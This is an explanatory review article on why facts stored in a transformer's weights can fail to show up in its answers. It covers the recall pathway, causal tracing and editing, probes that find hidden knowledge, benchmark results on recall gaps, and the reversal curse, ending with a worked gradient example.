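# Why stored knowledge fails to reach behavior in transformers

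## How does a transformer store a fact and bring it out?

Large language models learn facts about the world while they learn to predict text. The facts are stored in the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge. A model can store a fact and still fail to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collects between 202 and 595 examples of one such failure from each of six open models. To illustrate it, the paper describes a model that correctly completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but gets "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong.

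Cases like this, in which a model holds information that its output does not reflect, are called knowledge-action gaps. Another example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that goes from B to A. Explaining either one requires some understanding of how a transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, gets from the prompt to the next word.

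### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 80 in Llama 3 70B). One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token.

The layers add to the vectors instead of replacing them. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

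$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m$ from its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each head uses one pair of weight matrices to determine which positions it reads from and another pair to determine what it copies from them. In an ordinary language model, a position can read only from itself and positions to its left.

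The MLP works on each position separately, and it has about two thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the description of it that most later work builds on. Ignoring constants, the output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ is a key. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input matches the pattern that the key detects, and $f$ cuts off weak matches. Each $v_i$ is a value, a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look at the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found a recognizable pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers (the passage ends in the word "substitutes")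 and more often topical in the upper layers (the passage is about a TV show). The layer usually combines many values rather than retrieving one fact from one value. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value that contributed to it.

Training fills these memories. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. No step stores a fact as a record with a subject, a relation and an object. Training on the sentence "John Lennon married Yoko Ono" makes "Yoko" more probable after "John Lennon married", and anything else the model learns from the sentence is a side effect.

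A model can also get facts from its prompt. If the prompt already contains that sentence, attention heads can copy "Yoko Ono" from it without a lookup in the weights. They can also copy from text the model has just produced. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so a fact retrieved from the weights becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. A right answer at the end of a chain of thought therefore does not show that the model could have combined the same facts within a single pass.

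### Instruments for looking inside

Nobody can read facts directly from billions of weights, so researchers mostly study the vectors in the residual stream. Some methods only read these vectors, but only methods that change them give evidence about cause.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read information, such as the nationality of the person in the prompt, from a model's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information in decodable form. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. The usual safeguard against the second problem is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

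The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Like a probe, the logit lens does not establish what causes the model's output. A meaningless result from an early layer is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the layer may hold it in a format that the output matrix cannot decode.

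Patchscopes uses the model itself to interpret its internal vectors. The experimenter takes a vector from one forward pass and inserts it into another, whose prompt lists descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder for the vector. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector encoded John Lennon. The method can recover a whole name, whereas the logit lens gives single tokens. But moving the vector to a new context may distort the result, and the original pass may not have used the information that the second pass describes.

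Patching means replacing an internal vector with one from another run or layer and observing the effect on the output. Restoring a vector from a normal run in a corrupted run tests whether that vector is enough to recover the answer. Overwriting it in a normal run tests whether the answer depends on it. A null result in the second test is hard to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. A positive result in either test locates a vector that carries the fact, but the weights that supplied the fact may be some distance away.

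Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to other positions at chosen layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced it to find out when information moves between positions, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). If blocking a connection lowers the probability of the right answer, important information was passing through it at those layers. They block several adjacent layers at once because the information may already have moved at an earlier layer.

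### "The spouse of John Lennon is"

The standard account of recall comes from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In this account, when the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", the MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes of Lennon to the vector at "Lennon", such as music, the Beatles, Liverpool and presumably Yoko Ono. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "spouse", to the final position, "is". In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position read from "Lennon" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

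The evidence for the first step began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL under three conditions: a clean run, a corrupted run with random noise on the subject's tokens, and a corrupted run in which they restored a single clean vector $h$. The indirect effect of that vector on the right answer $o$ is

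$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_{*}[o]$$

where the asterisk marks the corrupted run. This procedure is called causal tracing. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of them. At that token the MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, and attention only 1.6. The last token matters because it is the only one from which the model can read the whole name.

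In 2023, Geva and colleagues then examined what the vector there contains. The top tokens that the logit lens gives for GPT-2's "Iron Man" vector include Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. Across about 1,200 queries, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia passages. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

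Attention knockout showed that the final position reads the relation words before the subject, since the critical layers for the relation are lower. Blocking it from reading the relation words reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking it from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60%. Just before extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector, and the attention update moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues saw attention do this in 68.2% of queries and MLPs in 31.3%, with some overlap, so attention is the usual pathway but not the only one. In 30 to 39% of the extractions, they also found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute, which means that attention stores at least some facts.

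### How well the account has held up

Meng and colleagues drew a bold conclusion from their tracing: that a single middle MLP layer can store a fact, and that any of these layers would do. They tested it by writing facts in. If the second matrix $W$ of an MLP acts as a memory that returns value $v$ for key $k$, then one can insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ with the update

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

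where $C$ records how keys are usually distributed, so that the change disturbs other memories as little as possible. It worked. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test.

A successful edit is much weaker evidence than it seems that a fact is stored at the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same edit to 652 facts in GPT-J at nine layers, and average success scores were above 96% at every layer but the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the causal tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can evidently override a fact from a layer where the fact is not stored. Tracing results are also unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for such experiments, reports that tracing places the Eiffel Tower's location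 at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer the most thorough correction in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 prompts per model, they froze the subject's vector at some layer and copied it into all higher ones, to find the earliest layer after which the answer no longer needed processing at the subject. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which fits the older account. They then tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they filled the skipped layers with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and searched for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German". The sets contained several layers, often with gaps between them. When the search could also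 use deeper layers, for about 80% of facts it found a different set that also worked. They call the view that specific MLP layers store specific facts "simplistic and misleading".

The pattern may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar early MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models early attention contributed more than the MLPs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports an early attention effect in Qwen, but finds it secondary to the effect at the usual MLP site. The same paper finds that site in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. For one of these models, LLaDA-8B, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring the first layer's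 attention has an effect of 0.24, restoring the next eight MLPs has an effect of 0.78, and restoring both has an effect of 0.94. Perhaps early attention assembles the name and the MLPs then look up the fact, with the contribution of each varying between models. That would reconcile most of these results, but nobody has shown it.

So the evidence supports the broad pathway but not the idea that each fact is stored in one specific location. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong, which seems right as long as MLPs are understood to be one storage place among others.

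### Information moves only upward

However a transformer stores facts, a layer can use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream but can't send anything back to them within the same forward pass. Each layer also has its own weights, so a fact stored in one layer isn't automatically available in another. Suppose the MLP in layer 8 holds the entry that leads from John Lennon to Yoko Ono. The lookup works if a vector for John Lennon is present when the pass reaches layer 8. If the model only identifies the person as John Lennon at layer 20, it can no longer use that entry. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because it lets layer 20 read other positions but only what lower layers have already written there. Since a forward pass runs each layer only once, the model can look up the fact after layer 20 only if training has stored a second copy in a higher layer.

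The problem rarely affects questions about a single fact, because the name is in the prompt from the start, but it may affect questions that need two facts in sequence. If the model writes out the intermediate answer, the problem goes away, because the next pass starts again from the first layer with the new token in its input.

The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found suggests that second copies of a fact are common. The strict version of the constraint, that each fact is stored in only one layer, is therefore wrong for most facts. The alternative sets of layers they found ended on average at layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. The upper half of the network therefore still has few stored facts to draw on, at least on average. They note that it is unclear whether a model uses these deeper sets of layers when no one is intervening on it.

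### Where a fact can get lost

A fact in the weights can fail to reach the answer at several points along this pathway. The earliest is storage. The entry for Lennon's marriage responds to a vector for "John Lennon", but a prompt about Yoko Ono produces a different vector, and training may not have created an entry for it. The model may also identify the right entity too late, after the layers that could use it.

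Retrieving a fact can also depend on the kind of text in which the model learned it. The vector at "Lennon" varies with the words before it, enough that Meng and colleagues averaged their keys over 50 random prefixes before inserting a fact. If a person appeared in only one kind of training text, the vector that another kind of text produces for the same name may not match the stored key. Finally, the fact may be in the residual stream without the final position extracting it. An attribute that ranks 1,000th in the subject's vector needs the right attention head to pick it out. If that step fails, a probe could find the answer even though the model does not output it.

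Two limits of this research affect how widely these explanations apply. First, studies of the recall pathway select prompts that the model already completes correctly, so explanations of failed recall are partly extrapolated from successful recall. Second, most experiments on unused knowledge measure a narrow kind of behavior: whether a model answers a short factual question, often judged by its next token alone. A model that fails to name Lennon's wife and a model that fails to apply a stored safety rule while writing code both have a knowledge-action gap, but evidence about the first does not necessarily apply to the second.

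## How can a model be shown to hold a fact it does not use?

A researcher cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacks the fact or failed to retrieve it. To show that the model holds the fact, the researcher needs a second measurement on which the same model succeeds. This can be behavioral, such as a prompt closer to the training text, or internal, such as a probe on the residual stream. Researchers have found both kinds of evidence, and the behavioral kind is considerably stronger.

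### The same fact in different settings

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark for distinguishing facts a model lacks from facts it stores but fails to retrieve. It has ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money, with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

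Two of the tasks test whether a model encodes this fact. In the first, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article from the words "along with bassist". In the second, it gets the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. Four other tasks test recall with short questions and no passage. Two differently worded direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

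Each model attempted each task eight times. If $c$ of the answers to task $q$ were right and $i$ were wrong, its grade is $g(q) = c/(c+i)$. With $E_f$ for the two passage tasks about fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four short questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The encoding tasks never allow a chain of thought, because the model might use it to work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues ran the short questions both with and without one. These are the results for four of their 13 models, in percent of facts:

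| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with a chain of thought | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Even with a chain of thought, they fail on 11 to 12%. Rare facts are the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth, but it directly recalls only 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

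These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks but knows it only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the tasks were equally hard. Requiring a model to pass all four tasks also inflates the difference between rare and popular facts. If the chance of passing each task were 89% for rare facts and 96% for popular ones, the model would know 63% and 85% of them, almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's figures. The true distortion is smaller than in these examples, because a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others.

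The gap itself isn't an artifact of the counting rule, though. A pass requires a majority of the graded attempts, so passing one task and failing another about the same fact is usually not just bad luck. The failures also follow a pattern. The larger models fail only the reverse questions for 40 to 50% of the facts they do not know. Wording matters much less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between questions that follow the source text closely and questions in more natural language.

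### Reverse questions and the forward route

Both encoding tasks ask for the entity that comes second in the source text. Passing them shows that a model can recall Bobby Paterson when given Love and Money, but not that it can recall the band when given Paterson. If storage is direction-specific, a model that fails the reverse question may lack that fact rather than hold it without using it.

Calderon and colleagues argue against this reading. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this asymmetry in *The Reversal Curse*. In multiple choice, however, nine of the 13 models do better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four do about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to produce it in one.

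A model can answer the reverse multiple-choice question correctly without storing an entry that leads from Bobby Paterson to his band. The question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Because "Love and Money" is in the prompt, the model can use the forward route, from band to bassist, and compare the result with the question. In the standard account of recall, the MLPs would add "Bobby Paterson" to the vector at "Love and Money", and attention could match it with the name in the question. The forward route is much less use on the open question, which gives the model no candidate to start from.

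Direction-specific storage therefore predicts the same multiple-choice result as storage in both directions, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Any test using Wikipedia facts would have difficulty doing so, because nobody knows in which orders the training text stated each fact. GPT-5 presumably answers many of the reverse questions correctly because it saw those facts in both orders.

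The direct questions don't have this problem. GPT-5 fails them for about 17% of the facts it encodes, even though they ask for the fact in the same direction in which the model has just completed it. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can hold a fact and fail to recall it.

### Why a chain of thought helps with one-step questions

In models trained to reason, a chain of thought recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that they encode but do not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they do not encode. This difference suggests that the encoding tasks detect stored facts. The gains are largest where direct recall is weakest. For GPT-5, a chain of thought shrinks the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

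This seems odd, because none of the questions needs more than one step. Reasoning models gave more consistent answers with a chain of thought. This counts against one explanation Calderon and colleagues considered, that a chain of thought just makes the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

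In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, using the model's option to turn reasoning on or off. They replaced its chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4% on 1,000 simpler questions built from templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain depends on the length of the text as well as the reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

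It isn't clear what the model does with the filler. The filler tokens cannot carry an intermediate result from an upper layer back to the first, because they are the same whatever the model has computed. They add positions at which the model can look things up, but don't add depth. Filler must therefore help in a different way from writing out the intermediate answer to a two-hop query.

The content of a real chain of thought also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model had written, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when it had a list of the first nine. A model probably learns who the tenth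 king was from text like this list, so the chain of thought may recreate a context like the one that WikiProfile's encoding tasks supply.

The method can also lead the model to wrong answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, chains whose facts were all true led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remains between chains for the same question.

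Gekhman and colleagues report that reasoning models often list candidate answers too. On a reverse question, a model that has written down "Love and Money" can check it by recalling the fact in the forward direction, as in multiple choice. So the smaller gap on reverse questions is also not evidence that models store the fact in both directions.

### Answers that rank first but never appear

Behavioral tests can only reveal a fact if some prompt brings it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that stay hidden even when a model has many attempts. They put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the right answer from the dataset was missing, they added it to the list. They then rated every candidate with a scoring function $S$,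 and measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs $(a, \tilde a)$, where $a$ is a right answer to question $q$ and $\tilde a$ is a wrong one. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of labeling it correct when prompted to judge it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's state after it has read the question and the candidate answer. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external score.

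The probe scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The margin was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. One such question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" a probability of nearly zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, at 0.465 against 0.024 for "BMW", but still rated it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

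The probe was trained on questions outside the test set, mostly ones the model answers correctly, so it could not have learned the test facts from its labels. At most, it learned how the model's state generally differs between right and wrong answers.

Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, and the forward-route objection applies here as well. If the training text mostly mentioned the B58 in descriptions of Volvo Buses, the model might have stored a link from the company to the bus but none from the bus to the company. It would then fail when given the question alone, but adding the candidate answer would let it use the link from the company. Some of this hidden knowledge could therefore be a result of the reversal curse. Each question also had only one wording, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better context might bring out many of the facts that seem accessible only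 to a probe.

The probe helps only a little. Selecting the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

### A probe that beats its own model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a much larger gap in a setting where it could be fatal. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on the model's 28 layers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of up to 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and call the difference, 53 percentage points, the gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

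Subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC is a mistake. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random hazardous case a higher score than a random harmless one, and it involves no cutoff. A detection rate depends heavily on the cutoff, and a model that raised the alarm every time would score 100%. Accuracy at least puts both on one scale, with the probe at about 96% and the model at 70%. Some of the remaining difference arises because the study searched replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to the care coordinator. With a better search, the model's detection rate rises to 72.9%.

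The probe's score also does not establish that the model recognizes hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already reached 96% at the lowest layer, where the state contains little more than the words of the message. It may well have learned from its labels which words or writing style go with hazards, without relying on any recognition of hazards by Qwen.

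The study's attempts to close the gap are more informative. If the model's state contains a correct verdict that does not reach the output, strengthening that verdict should correct the output. In Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, the best adjustment of hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29. In Qwen, Basu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal vectors into simpler features, and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Holding the top 20 at the values typical of detected hazards changed no verdicts. They suspect that later layers compensate for the change. But random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

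Adding a vector that points from the average missed hazard to the average detected one worked best. At low strength it fixed five cases and broke five, no better than a random vector. At high strength it fixed 19 of 79 and broke four of 65. The team had no time to test a random vector at that strength, but at half that strength the real vector clearly did better than a random one. This direction therefore probably influences the output. However, these counts cover only hazardous cases, so a vector that made every reply more alarmed would look just as good.

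The conclusion that models have near-perfect knowledge which current methods cannot release is too strong. We would also expect interventions to have weak effects if the probe reads information that plays little part in the model's answer.

### Knowledge lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, offer a simpler explanation for some gaps of this kind. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises in 1,200 trials, half of which had valid conclusions. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument not in its training data.

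It looks like deeply hidden knowledge, but most of it had reached the output. The model chooses between the two words by the margin

$$m = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO})$$

and answers YES if $m > 0$. The margin was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero in every trial. Replacing zero with a better threshold, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they moved the margins back toward zero. In Qwen3 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

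The task tests logical judgment rather than stored facts, and the probe's score partly reflected how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe reached 0.817 even without the premises. But the experiment shows why a probe's AUROC and a model's detection rate are not comparable. A misplaced threshold could explain much of what Basu and colleagues found. It cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because that paper compares rankings with rankings, and a bias that raised the scores of all candidate answers equally would not change their order.

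A probe may also be detecting something that is plain from the text. When models had to write out conclusions themselves, Villuri and colleagues could predict which ones were correct from ten visible features, such as length and completeness. With the 4B model, these features did better than the probes (0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading), because the model's wrong answers were often fragments. A similar problem could affect *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), which trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The two often disagreed, and on a set of questions about age stereotypes, the first probe beat one model by 29 points. But that probe was trained on labeled questions from the same dataset, so it may have learned regularities in the questions that the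 model never used.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text is a good check on whether the probe finds information beyond what the text alone provides. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that pass this check when predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with misleading wording, they were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for text-only classifiers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter check for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is to make the same prediction from the internal states of a different model that reads the same question. If that works as well as using the first model's own states, the probe is detecting the question's difficulty and not anything particular to the first model.

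Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. In the logic experiment, a small gap remains after all these corrections. On the 82 trials that Qwen3 4B got wrong, a probe trained on other arguments gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

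## Why does learning "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues used invented facts so that they could control the order in which a model saw the two parts of each fact. They had GPT-4 make up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on short sentences about these people. Thirty celebrities appeared only in sentences that gave the name first, and another 30 only in sentences that gave the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

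When a prompt followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. (Descriptions are longer, so they are harder to match exactly.) When the prompt reversed that order, the model was right at most 0.1% of the time. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset. This held for four model sizes with three training runs each. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one, but the difference was never significant.

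Berglund and colleagues added 30 more celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. They also trained the smallest model on a dataset of 40,000 documents. Neither change raised accuracy on the reversed questions. Order also mattered for instructions. Llama-1 models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of the questions correctly, but those trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" answered less than 7% correctly.

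Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed at least 96.7% of the facts, and all of them in most tests. Attention can copy the name from the prompt, so the weights don't need to store a link from the description to the name.

For the paper's best-known result, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79% of them. Given the names of those parents, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. It can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap, because the second question covered only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction. But this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, since nobody knows what GPT-4's training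 text contained. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, though this is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry, because Llama-1 models without any such training showed it too.

"B is A" is shorthand here. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task as getting from $b$ to $a$ under the inverse relation $R^{-1}$, after training on the fact $a\,R\,b$. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of". A model that simply swapped the two names in every sentence would often be wrong, since "Alice likes Bob" implies nothing about whom Bob likes.

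### The same asymmetry in pretraining

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, which may work differently from fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a given output, without retraining the model.

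One prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the invented name Zorald Pfaff as its completion. Training sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a high influence on the completion across many wordings, while those with the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first sentences did not change their influence, so that influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact about him.

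Translation followed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on the largest model. The influence fell to 0.030 when the Mandarin came first and 0.020 when the text contained only the Mandarin. Influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes around the final weights, so they could miss generalization that builds up over a long training run. The fine-tuning experiments don't have this limitation, and they found the same asymmetry.

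### What one training step changes

A very small model is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a model predicts the next token from the current one alone. It represents token $a$ by a one-hot vector $e_a$, which has a 1 in position $a$ and zeros everywhere else, and computes a list of scores, or logits, $z = We_a$. Multiplying $W$ by $e_a$ picks out column $a$, so this column holds the scores of everything that might follow $a$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

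$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Training on "$a$ to $b$" means reducing the loss $-\log p_b$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is $p - e_b$, and with respect to the weights it is $(p - e_b)\,e_a^{\top}$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(e_b - p)\,e_a^{\top}$$

Because of the factor $e_a^{\top}$, every column of this matrix is zero except column $a$. A query about $b$ reads column $b$, where nothing has happened:

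$$\Delta W e_b = \eta\,(e_b - p)\,(e_a^{\top}e_b) = 0$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, Lennon, Ono and Bowie, in that order. All weights start at zero, so every token has a probability of one third. One step on "Lennon to Ono" with $\eta = 3$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After "Lennon", the scores are now −1, 2 and −1, and the probability of "Ono" has risen from 33% to 91%. After "Ono", the scores are still all zero, so the probability of "Lennon" is still 33%. Repeating the sentence would not change this, no matter how often. The reverse fact would be stored as the top score in the second column, and only a text in which "Lennon" follows "Ono" would raise that score.

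Real models don't use one-hot vectors. They give each token a dense vector, and these vectors overlap slightly. Suppose Lennon and Ono have vectors $u_a$ and $u_b$ of length 1 with a product $u_a \cdot u_b = 0.1$. The same training step now changes the scores after "Ono" by

$$\Delta W u_b = \eta\,(e_b - p)\,(u_a \cdot u_b)$$

which is a tenth of the change after "Lennon". One might hope that a little of the reverse fact leaks through in this way. But the change has the same direction as before, toward Ono. The scores after "Ono" become −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so the probability of "Ono" following itself rises to 40% and that of "Lennon" falls to 30%. Overlap makes the model treat Ono a bit more like Lennon, and what it has learned about Lennon is that Ono comes next.

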